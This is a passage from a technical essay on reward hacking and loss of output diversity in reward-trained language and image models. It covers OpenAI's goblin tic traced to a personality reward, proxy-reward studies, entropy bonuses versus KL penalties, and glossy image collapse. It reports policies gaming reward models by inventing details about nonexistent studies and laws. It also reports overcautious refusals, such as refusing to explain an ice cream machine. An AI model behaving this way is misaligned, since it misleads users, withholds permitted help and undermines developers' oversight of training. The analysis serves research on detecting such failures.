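The post's author called the conclusions uncertain and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published soon afterwards, showed lower entropy after human-feedback training. A commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote a much narrower range of poetry than text-davinci-002, because it kept rhyming even when told not to.

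Reward training may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. If some of those models had acquired an attractor from a reward, supervised learning on their outputs could have passed it on to text-davinci-002.

Later work supports the idea that supervised learning can narrow a model's outputs without any reward. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that supervised fine-tuning often reduces diversity of meaning because the fine-tuning data are less varied than the pretraining text. It also reports that this loss gets worse as models grow. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steepest losses of diversity in the Olmo 3 reasoning model, such as 78% on questions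 from PRISM, to fine-tuning on answers from only two teacher models.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, but OpenAI could examine its own rewards when a new attractor appeared in ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company found.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated the cause.

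ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option was Nerdy. Its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response. The prompt's instruction to use playful language explains part of this difference.

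*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the context requires, and recommends counting unwarranted uses separately from all uses. When OpenAI searched for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were warranted.

### Comparing rewards for the same task

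To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. The method requires only saved outputs and their scores:

1. Collect outputs that the policy wrote for the same task.
2. Separate those that contain the suspect feature, here "goblin" or "gremlin", from those that do not.
3. For each reward used in training, compare the scores of the two groups.
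4. Repeat this across datasets and look for a reward that consistently scores the feature higher.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs within a task prevents the common mistake of attributing a reward difference between tasks to goblins. Suppose fantasy tasks earn an average reward of 0.8 and half of their outputs mention goblins, while tax questions earn 0.4 and 5% of their outputs do. With 100 outputs of each kind, those with goblins average 0.76 and those without average 0.54, even if mentioning goblins has no effect on the reward. Within each kind of task, outputs with and without goblins would have the same average reward.

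OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward. Even if creature words had no effect on the reward, outputs containing them would score higher in about half the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and a fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for two words that people already suspected, but it would be weak if OpenAI had searched through a thousand words, because around 13 would pass the same test by chance. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate tics in one sample and testing them in another, which would avoid this problem.

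Even within a task, outputs with goblins may also be funnier or more playful than the others, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used two stricter comparisons in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families against proxy reward models from the same two families, and estimated gold reward with two larger reward models.

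In the first comparison, they paired responses to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. A judge model described the differences in 228 pairs. Formatting, bullet points, concluding summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers appeared mainly in the responses that the proxies overrated. In the second comparison, they used fixed rules to remove one feature from a response, left the rest unchanged, and scored it again.

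The two comparisons gave different results for concluding summaries. These were more common in overrated responses, but removing them usually lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so the proxies had not overrated the summaries themselves. An audit that only compared outputs with and without a summary could have identified the wrong feature. OpenAI could have run a similar check by replacing each goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again, but it does not mention such a test in its post.

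Formatting mattered for only one of the proxies. It accounted for 35% of the proxy–gold gap when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, and for at most 4% when either policy trained against the Llama proxy. In the first case, its share was negative early in training, so the policy came to exploit a habit that the proxy had initially underrated. All the removal rules together explained only 6% to 30% of the gap, so this kind of audit would miss much of the exploitation unless someone thought of the right feature to check.

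Differences in proxy reward also predicted fairly well which habits would grow. The Qwen proxy scored invented details above admissions of uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before reward training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented details in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer. Both proxies scored agreeing with a user's wrong answer about the same as disagreeing, and policies' tendency to agree hardly changed. Gold reward leveled off in these runs without falling much, so Wang and colleagues observed exploitation with little overoptimization.

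### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increase would have been much smaller without the prompt if mentions started out much rarer there. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. The parallel rise is good evidence for this, though another reward that slightly favored creatures everywhere could have produced a similar pattern.

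A small experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that earlier training affects whether a habit spreads beyond the system prompt it was trained under. A goblin habit trained under one system prompt appeared in 63.8% of outputs under that prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When an earlier stage of training had taught the same habit, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. Without the earlier stage, reward hacking spread more readily than the goblin habit, appearing in 78.0% of outputs under the training prompt and 27.0% under the others.

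The overuse of "goblin" could also spread from one model to the next through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that a reward has made common can end up in those examples. Training on them makes the model produce the word more often, which can put more of it in the next round of data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. An audit of only GPT-5.5's rewards might therefore have missed the source of the habit.

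OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made these changes together, their effects are hard to separate. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

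Users and employees noticed the goblins, which had not been revealed by a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. OpenAI's post reports no measurement of entropy or output diversity, but such a measurement probably would not have revealed the problem. Suppose "goblin" went from 1 word in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000. The entropy of whether the next word is "goblin" would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0025 nats, so the tic would slightly increase total entropy if nothing else changed. The post also reports no measured loss of quality, and OpenAI concedes that a single goblin could be charming. The case is good evidence that a reward can create an attractor, but it does not establish that the model was overoptimized.

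### Story patterns that word counts miss

Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone suspects a pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines two patterns in stories that are harder to see: the emotional arc, or how the mood changes over the story, and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the researchers trained models with methods meant to preserve diversity. Developers usually test those methods by comparing words or embeddings, which can stay varied while every story follows the same arc.

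The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploited and amplified preferences that were only implicit in the data. As with preference collapse, if annotators only slightly prefer hopeful endings, a policy could learn to end most of its stories that way. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether readers want that many hopeful endings, which can't be determined from a preference for one hopeful story over one sad story.

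A developer who suspects that a reward model favors a particular story arc could label the stories that use it, then check whether the model scores them higher than other stories written for the same prompt. OpenAI used the same kind of paired comparison for goblins.

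## Summarization models: diversity in healthy and overoptimized runs

Two later studies measured both the diversity and quality of summaries on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues trained on. In one, reward training made a policy's summaries of each post both better and much more alike. In the other, the policies that went wrong became less predictable.

### Better summaries with less variety

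In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries to produce their reference model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and optimized a policy against it with PPO. They used a KL penalty weight of 0.05, which had balanced performance and overoptimization well in early experiments.

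To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct n-grams, corrected for length, and measured embedding distance. They also used a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and scored a set of summaries as more diverse the more contradictions it had. They applied each measure within prompts, to the 16 summaries of one post, and across prompts, to one summary from each post.

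After reward training, within-prompt diversity was much lower by n-grams and embeddings, while the contradiction measure hardly changed. Across-prompt diversity was slightly lower. Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models, an older open family, on parts of the same data. Here are the averages for three of the five sizes, before and after reward training:

| OPT model | Distinct n-grams, within prompt | Embedding distance, within prompt | Embedding distance, across prompts |
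|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

The largest OPT policy wrote nearly the same summary each of the 16 times it summarized a post. Its summaries of different posts still differed as much as before, so it had not settled on one template for every post. This loss of diversity matters little to a reader who wants a single good summary.

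OPT reward models with 125 million parameters predicted human preferences correctly 48% of the time, no better than chance, and those with 1.3 billion did so 54% of the time. If each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, as seems likely, within-prompt diversity fell about as much under a useless reward as under a slightly informative one. Across-prompt diversity might be the better warning sign, but I would treat this as a hypothesis to test elsewhere. It fell most at the smallest size, yet the 350-million-parameter reward model was also at chance (50%), and its policy's across-prompt distance fell only from 0.73 to 0.71.

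GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each summary with a human-written one. The reward-trained LLaMA policy beat the human-written summary more often than the reference model did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in its training data. The reward model predicted human preferences fairly well on news, with 72% accuracy compared with 76% on Reddit. Keeping the best of 16 samples from the reference model gave even better summaries, and their across-prompt diversity, measured by n-grams and embeddings, was similar to or higher than the reference model's. So reinforcement learning, and not just the use of a reward model, made summaries of different posts more alike.

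The evidence from human raters is more limited. On 25 Reddit posts, they preferred the reward-trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones in 48% of judgments, against 40% for the reference model. On 25 news articles, human raters gave both models 30%, while GPT-4 gave them 24% and 8%, respectively. Each human figure is based on 50 judgments and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the claim of better summaries rests mainly on GPT-4's judgments.

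Kirk and colleagues also compared only finished models, so the gold reward might have peaked earlier in training and already begun to fall. But the reward-trained policy was still better than the model it started from, and a developer who stopped training at the first large loss of within-prompt diversity might have given up much of that improvement. A fall in diversity is therefore not sufficient evidence of overoptimization.

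They also studied instruction following, using existing models based on LLaMA-7B. Reward training helped, most clearly on unfamiliar instructions with several steps, but in initial experiments they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that the diversity measures work poorly on long answers, especially as reward-trained models tend to write longer ones.

### A stronger KL penalty that reduced diversity

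Kirk and colleagues tried KL weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher weights hold the policy closer to the reference model, but they reduced within-prompt diversity further instead of recovering it, and generally gave worse summaries.

The formula for the optimal policy implies the opposite. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) expresses that formula in terms of people's preference probabilities, which training raises to the power 1/β. Suppose 60% of people prefer one summary to another, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.05, a correct reward multiplies the preferred summary's relative odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5, which should leave the policy almost as varied as the reference model.

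The policies with heavy penalties were presumably far from their optimum. Kirk and colleagues did not explain why, and PPO can fail in several ways when the penalty dominates the reward. A developer who monitors diversity can't calculate a run's healthy level from β alone.

### Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus

If loss of diversity caused overoptimization, rewarding diversity should help prevent it. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün tested an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They had a theoretical reason to expect it to work, because they showed that the core of SimPO's loss follows from maximizing reward plus entropy. SimPO is a successful method that learns from a fixed set of preferences without a reference model. It also divides by response length and requires a minimum margin between good and bad responses, neither of which follows from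 the derivation.

They trained Pythia models, another open family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The policies wrote new summaries throughout training, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results with human-written summaries to give a win rate. If r(y) is the reward model's score for a summary y with |y| tokens, the two kinds of run maximized the averages of

KL penalty: r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y))

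entropy bonus: r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y)

The bonus is larger when the policy assigns its own summary a lower probability. Averaged over many summaries, it is roughly β times the token entropy. Without the division by length, a policy could increase its bonus by writing longer summaries.

Çağatan and Akgün tried six values of β for the bonus, from 0.01 to 0.5. For the KL penalty they used 0.05, as Kirk and colleagues had. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update:

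| Model | Bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ | KL penalty, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | overoptimized | stable | – | stable |
| 2.8 billion | overoptimized | overoptimized | overoptimized | stable |
| 6.9 billion | overoptimized | stable | – | stable |

The KL-penalized runs tolerated a learning rate at least ten times higher than the runs with the bonus. At 2.8 billion parameters, no run with the bonus beat the model it started from, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty. The smallest model did improve with the bonus at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but it improved about as much with the bonus set to zero, so it was the low learning rate that kept it stable.

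The entropy bonus shrank during training in the stable runs but grew in the overoptimized ones. The stable runs agree with Kirk and colleagues' result, since policies in both studies became more predictable as they improved. The disagreement is about failing policies, which became less predictable here.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed. Oddly, the middle-sized model failed at a rate where the smaller and larger ones were stable, which they concede could be due to chance. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six bonus sizes, which makes bad luck in a single run less likely, but those runs would share any peculiarity of the starting model or reward model. The results also come from one task and one family of models. Çağatan and Akgün tried to extend the study to a dataset of chat preferences but gave up because they could not get the standard baselines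 to work.

### How a policy gains reward by spreading out

An exploit can raise entropy when the reward model overrates many kinds of unusual text, as in the earlier example of the hundred nonsense strings. This rise is easy to mistake for healthy exploration.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for producing such text. Suppose a policy gives each token of an ordinary summary a probability of 50%. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.07 points. If the policy moves to strange summaries whose tokens each have a probability of 5%, the bonus rises to 0.30. The bonus doesn't depend on the quality of the text or on how likely the reference model is to write it.

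The KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the policy back harder the further it drifts into text to which the reference model gives low probability. If the reference model would give each of those strange tokens a probability of 0.1%, a 50-token summary has a log-ratio of 196 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 9.8 points, while the reward model's scores, which were rescaled during training, typically vary by about 1 point. Çağatan and Akgün describe the entropy bonus as lacking this restoring force.

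The entropy bonus is largest when a policy chooses every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000, such a policy would have an entropy of 10.8 nats per token, so the bonus would be 5.4 points at β = 0.5, enough to outweigh a very poor score from the reward model, but only 0.11 at β = 0.01. The bonus alone therefore can't explain why runs with the smallest β also failed. Those runs also had no KL penalty, which may have been enough to cause the failure at a high learning rate.

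Çağatan and Akgün tried to separate these explanations by reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded predictable text. If the missing reference model were the whole problem, the reversal should not have helped, but it did at 1 billion parameters. With β at 0.05 or 0.1, training was stable at 10⁻⁶, and at 0.05 the win rate was competitive with the KL-penalized run's. At 2.8 billion parameters, no setting worked. A weak reward for predictability left the proxy reward flat, while a stronger one eventually led to overoptimization. The entropy bonus probably contributed to the smaller model's failure, but penalizing entropy is not a reliable safeguard.

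They also checked whether individual updates were too large. The KL divergence between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded in the KL-penalized runs but kept growing in the runs with an entropy bonus, including some that looked fine early on. Cutting PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing. Total distance from the reference model predicted overoptimization poorly, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at distances similar to those that the other two sizes reached without collapsing.

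Rising entropy therefore does not rule out overoptimization. In these runs it was the better warning sign, and it may be for some agents late in training. But Çağatan and Akgün call their evidence correlational, and it comes from one summarization task. Using rising entropy as an alarm on that basis would repeat the mistake of those who trusted falling diversity.

The bonus also measures something narrower than the diversity of the summaries. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward training affect the two differently. Kirk and colleagues measured finished outputs, whereas Çağatan and Akgün measured token probabilities. Outputs can share content even when their tokens are hard to predict, as with the wedding parties.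 So the failing Pythia policies might also have lost across-prompt diversity, and an embedding measure could have shown whether they did.

Some rewards for variety seem to help. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that its method increased the diversity of both wording and meaning. GPT-4 also scored the resulting models above ordinarily trained ones on MT-Bench, a set of test questions unlike the training data. For two of the models, the reward model's scores were about the same under both methods, so those scores would not have shown the difference. These findings are another reason not to conclude from the Pythia results that variety itself is harmful.

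### Mode collapse as a "clear symptom"

Kirk and colleagues' results count against the view in *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) that mode collapse, a sharp fall in output diversity, is a "clear symptom" of reward hacking. Mukobi and colleagues had seen policies fall into repeated apologies, irrelevant platitudes and messages from imaginary technical support teams when answering questions, many of them hostile.

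SuperHF replaces PPO with supervised learning. The policy generates 16 answers to a prompt and trains on the one a reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the starting model. This repeats for each new prompt. To detect collapse, the SuperHF paper compares pairs of answers to prompts from the same dataset using METEOR, a score that normally compares a machine translation with a human one. A high average means that answers to different prompts resemble each other, so across-prompt diversity is low.

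Two runs starting from LLaMA-7B differed only in the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy earned the highest reward, and its answers became very similar to one another. With a penalty weight of 0.35, reward leveled off slightly lower, and the similarity among answers barely changed from LLaMA-7B's.

The comparison shows that stronger optimization caused a collapse in diversity, but not that quality fell. The reward on the graph came from a second reward model, which was trained on the other half of the same preference data and can share the first model's errors. The two models scored answers very similarly, and their average accuracy was only 67%.

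An answer from a run without the penalty is better evidence. When a user asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the policy replied that the conversation violated its community standards and could not continue. It gave the same reply, or a close variant, to nearly every hostile question and to some harmless ones. Some of this similarity may have been appropriate, because a refusal is often the right answer to a hostile question. But refusing to discuss ice cream is plainly exploitation, and the content of the repeated reply is much stronger evidence of it than the similarity score.

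GPT-4's ratings add some support. Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers for relevance, directness, bias and reward hacking at different penalty weights. Lower weights raised the reward but often worsened these ratings. However, they prompted GPT-4 to look for needless niceties and platitudes when rating reward hacking, so that rating partly measures the formulaic style it is supposed to help explain. The average rating stayed good over a wide range of penalties and worsened at the extremes. A very strong penalty should keep answers about as varied as the starting model's, so collapse would not explain poor ratings there.

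In a separate comparison of eight finished models, GPT-4 gave low ratings to both PPO policies and to the SuperHF policy trained from plain LLaMA. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that these three may be overoptimized. But GPT-4 preferred that SuperHF policy to plain LLaMA 72% of the time. The 640 comparisons covered 28 pairings, and about 23 comparisons per pairing is too few to show which policies had got worse.

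Weakening the penalty did not always raise the reward, either. In their PPO runs, the average reward was −2.86 with no penalty and −1.85 with a weight of 0.2, because training without the penalty was unstable. The penalty preserved diversity in SuperHF, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced it. SuperHF penalizes forward KL and PPO penalizes reverse KL, which might explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

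Mukobi and colleagues' results support only the weaker claim that a policy that exploits its reward model can end up giving one answer to many questions. Calling this a clear symptom of overoptimization would also require evidence that healthy policies seldom lose diversity. Two of their settings, a moderate penalty and a start from an instruction-tuned model, did combine high reward with varied answers. But Kirk and colleagues' policy improved while losing most of its within-prompt diversity and a little of its across-prompt diversity. Any useful threshold would therefore have to depend on which kind of diversity fell and what the task requires.

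## Image generators that converge on one glossy style

Reward training can also make image generators less diverse. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe generators that produced the same smooth, overexposed pictures for very different prompts. They call this preference mode collapse and define it as a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on narrow, high-scoring outputs. They assume in this definition that the narrowing is exploitation, but they also measured the proxy reward, several outside scores and diversity on the same trained models, so their results show whether the images got worse by other standards.

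### The generator and its reward model

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt, so the generator is a policy, like a language model.

Normally all the randomness is in the starting noise, but reinforcement learning needs the policy to try alternatives along the way. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds fresh noise at every step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. It then applies GRPO, which reinforces the steps that led to above-average images. The noise at each step has a fixed size, so the entropy of a step stays the same however similar the finished images become. A developer therefore can't detect a loss of diversity from the entropy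 of single steps and has to compare the finished images.

The reward model, HPS-v2.1, is a version of CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors. Its score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. Its developers fine-tuned it on people's rankings of images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that annotators were instructed to consider personal taste, image quality and the match with the prompt together. A model that learns a single score from such rankings can rate an attractive image highly even when it doesn't match the prompt.

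HPS-v2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt specified minimalism, but the image was oily and heavily rendered. A person gave it a low score, while HPS-v2.1 gave it a high one. When they added "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image, the image's score fell. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), who developed a similar training method, had already noticed in *DanceGRPO* that training on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to make images look "oily".

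### DivGenBench

To measure the collapse, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of diversity:

| | What the prompts vary | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | age, ethnicity, gender and 40 features, such as a receding hairline | average cosine similarity between faces (lower is more diverse) |
| Styles | 27 art styles, such as Baroque and Pointillism | range of real paintings that the images resemble, relative to the range for a set of real paintings |
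| Layouts | 80 types of object, in groups of two to five | one minus the average overlap of object positions between images for the same prompt |
| Tones | 18 keywords for brightness, contrast and saturation | standard deviations of the three properties, added together |

If half the images should be dark, with a brightness of 0.2, and half bright, with a brightness of 0.8, the standard deviation of brightness should be 0.3. If the generator renders the dark images at 0.6 instead, the standard deviation falls to 0.1.

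The layout measure tracks within-prompt diversity, and the other three mainly track across-prompt diversity. Because the prompts ask for different faces, styles and tones, a generator that draws everything in one style has also failed to follow the prompts. These diversity scores therefore partly measure quality, unlike Kirk and colleagues' comparison of 16 summaries of the same post. This makes a fall in them a more serious sign of trouble, but weaker evidence that diversity can stand in for a separate measure of quality.

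The layout measure is also flawed because counting errors can look like diversity. The measure is 0 for two images that show three objects in identical positions, but it rises to 0.25 if one of the images has a fourth object that nobody requested.

### FLUX before and after training

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO for 300 steps, once with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward and once with HPS-v2.1 and a CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt:

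| | FLUX | Trained on HPS-v2.1 | Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.060 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.744 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.950 |
| Face similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
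| Layout diversity | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tonal variance | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colors and positions. Training with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward raised that proxy reward by 18% but lowered GenEval by 22%. The aesthetic score, from a separate model of visual appeal, also fell. If either GenEval or the aesthetic score is a fair estimate of gold reward, this policy ended up worse than the model it started from. All four kinds of diversity also declined, and style coverage fell by three quarters.

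Two other quality scores went up, however. Q-Align, which rates visual quality, gave every model in the study between 4.87 and 4.97, so it hardly distinguishes them. The rise in ImageReward, another model of human preferences, is harder to dismiss. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, while HPS did so in only 53%. ImageReward is therefore imperfect, but it apparently doesn't just duplicate HPS.

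None of these scores is a true gold reward, but *GRPO-Guard* (2025) includes HPSv2 in a "gold score" for detecting reward hacking in generators trained on other rewards. If such a generator became glossier, this gold score might go up.

Adding CLIP to the reward restored most of the GenEval score, but the diversity measures no longer agreed. Faces became slightly more varied than FLUX's, while style coverage remained a quarter below FLUX's. Chen and colleagues also retrained DanceGRPO, and adding CLIP unexpectedly reduced its CLIP score from 0.293 to 0.286. In Xue and colleagues' own experiments, the same addition raised the score from 0.376 to 0.427, so the retrained version may not have worked as DanceGRPO's developers intended.

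The size of the diversity loss is also a poor guide to the size of the quality loss. When HPS-v2.1 was the only reward, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had almost the same final GenEval score (0.522 and 0.517), but DanceGRPO's style coverage was about three times as high (0.130 and 0.044).

The table compares only the beginning and end of training, so it cannot show whether diversity fell before quality did. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a generator during GRPO training and found that its images became steadily less varied throughout. A steady decline would give a developer no obvious point to stop training. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues instead report that images become alike in the later stages of training.

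### Human judgments

Chen and colleagues ran two studies with 20 evaluators each. In the first, evaluators saw five images for each of 100 prompts and chose the best. The images came from FLUX, three generators trained with existing methods, and one trained with the correction Chen and colleagues propose. The corrected generator won 48.2% of the overall votes, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. This is good evidence for the correction, but choosing the best of five images doesn't directly test whether Flow-GRPO had made FLUX worse.

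The second study used 80 sets of prompts from DivGenBench. Evaluators chose the generator whose images best showed the requested variety without repetition. For tones, FLUX received 26.7% of votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For styles, FLUX received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. People could therefore see the collapse that the automatic measures had found. However, each kind of diversity had only 20 sets, and the question combined variety with how well the images matched the prompt.

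The supplement to the 2026 conference version of the study, by Chen and colleagues, shows examples of these failures. When a prompt asked for "a very dark picture" of a room with a shelf, neither DanceGRPO nor Flow-GRPO made the room dark. Neither produced a pencil drawing when a prompt asked for one. FLUX failed on the same prompts in other ways, leaving out the shelf in the first and missing the scribbled style in the second.

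Better human evidence of lost quality comes from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which introduced the SRPO training method. Human evaluators judged generators trained directly on reward scores to be less realistic than the original FLUX. *GARDO* (2025) also reports that training FLUX with Flow-GRPO exploited the HPSv2 reward model, which added unnecessary detail to images and lowered their visual quality.

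### Correcting the reward's direction

Adding "realistic" to a prompt made HPS-v2.1 less generous to glossy images, but somebody had to think of the word. Chen and colleagues' method, D²-Align, learns a vector that does a similar job:

1. Freeze the generator and have it produce images for many prompts.
2. Take a prompt's vector e and a trainable vector b, which is the same for every prompt. Add b to e to get e₊ and subtract it to get e₋, rescaling both to length 1.
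3. Score each image against e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋) instead of e.
4. Adjust b for 3,000 steps to make these scores as high as possible.
5. Freeze b and train the generator to maximize the adjusted score, which takes 20 steps.

If b is small and at right angles to e, the vector in step 3 is approximately e + 2b. The correction then works like adding the same invisible word to every prompt.

The procedure for finding b looks for the direction that most increases the scores of FLUX's own images, without using labels for which images are too glossy. Chen and colleagues describe b as counteracting the reward model's bias, but the correction may work partly by rewarding images that resemble FLUX's, in which case it would act somewhat like a KL penalty.

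To see whether the correction would help a different training method, they left DanceGRPO's algorithm and settings alone and replaced only the reward. Here are the results, along with those for D²-Align:

| | FLUX | DanceGRPO, original reward | DanceGRPO, corrected reward | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 6.353 | 6.450 |
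| Face similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.253 |
| Layout diversity | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.636 |
| Tonal variance | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 | 0.412 |

The DanceGRPO comparison is the best evidence in the study that the reward's bias caused the narrowing, because only the reward changed. With the corrected reward, all four kinds of diversity slightly exceeded FLUX's. But the gain in HPS-v2.1 also shrank, from 0.051 to 0.009, so the corrected reward may simply have changed the generator less. Comparing the two runs at the same KL divergence from FLUX would help separate these explanations.

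D²-Align matched the HPS-v2.1 and GenEval scores of Flow-GRPO with CLIP added, but its style coverage was almost twice as high (0.253, against 0.133). A higher proxy reward evidently need not reduce diversity. This comparison is less controlled, because D²-Align trained for only 20 steps and used a different algorithm. SRPO also trained for 20 steps, without the correction, and reached a style coverage of 0.234, though its HPS-v2.1 score fell below FLUX's. Chen and colleagues also ran their own procedure with the uncorrected reward as a control, and it did worse on every measure they compared.

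Diversity rose above FLUX's, which should not have happened if the correction only held the generator close to FLUX. This is evidence against that explanation but isn't conclusive, because a generator that follows prompts better will also score higher on a benchmark whose prompts ask for variety.

### Reward bias and other causes

Liu, Li and colleagues argue that collapse can come from the training process as well as from imperfect rewards. A generator learns from its own images, so once it stops producing some kind of image, neither the reward nor the KL penalty provides a signal that would bring that kind back. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even an unbiased reward can narrow a policy.

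Their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. It trains the generator on groups of images with similar rewards, adds noise to the prompts' vectors and gives a bonus for images that differ from others in their group. At the same level of reward, diversity was 4% to 81% higher than with competing methods. Chen and colleagues reduced the collapse by changing the reward, but these results show that developers can also reduce it without correcting the reward's bias. *DiverseGRPO* attributes the collapse to scoring each image separately, which ignores how the images differ as a group.

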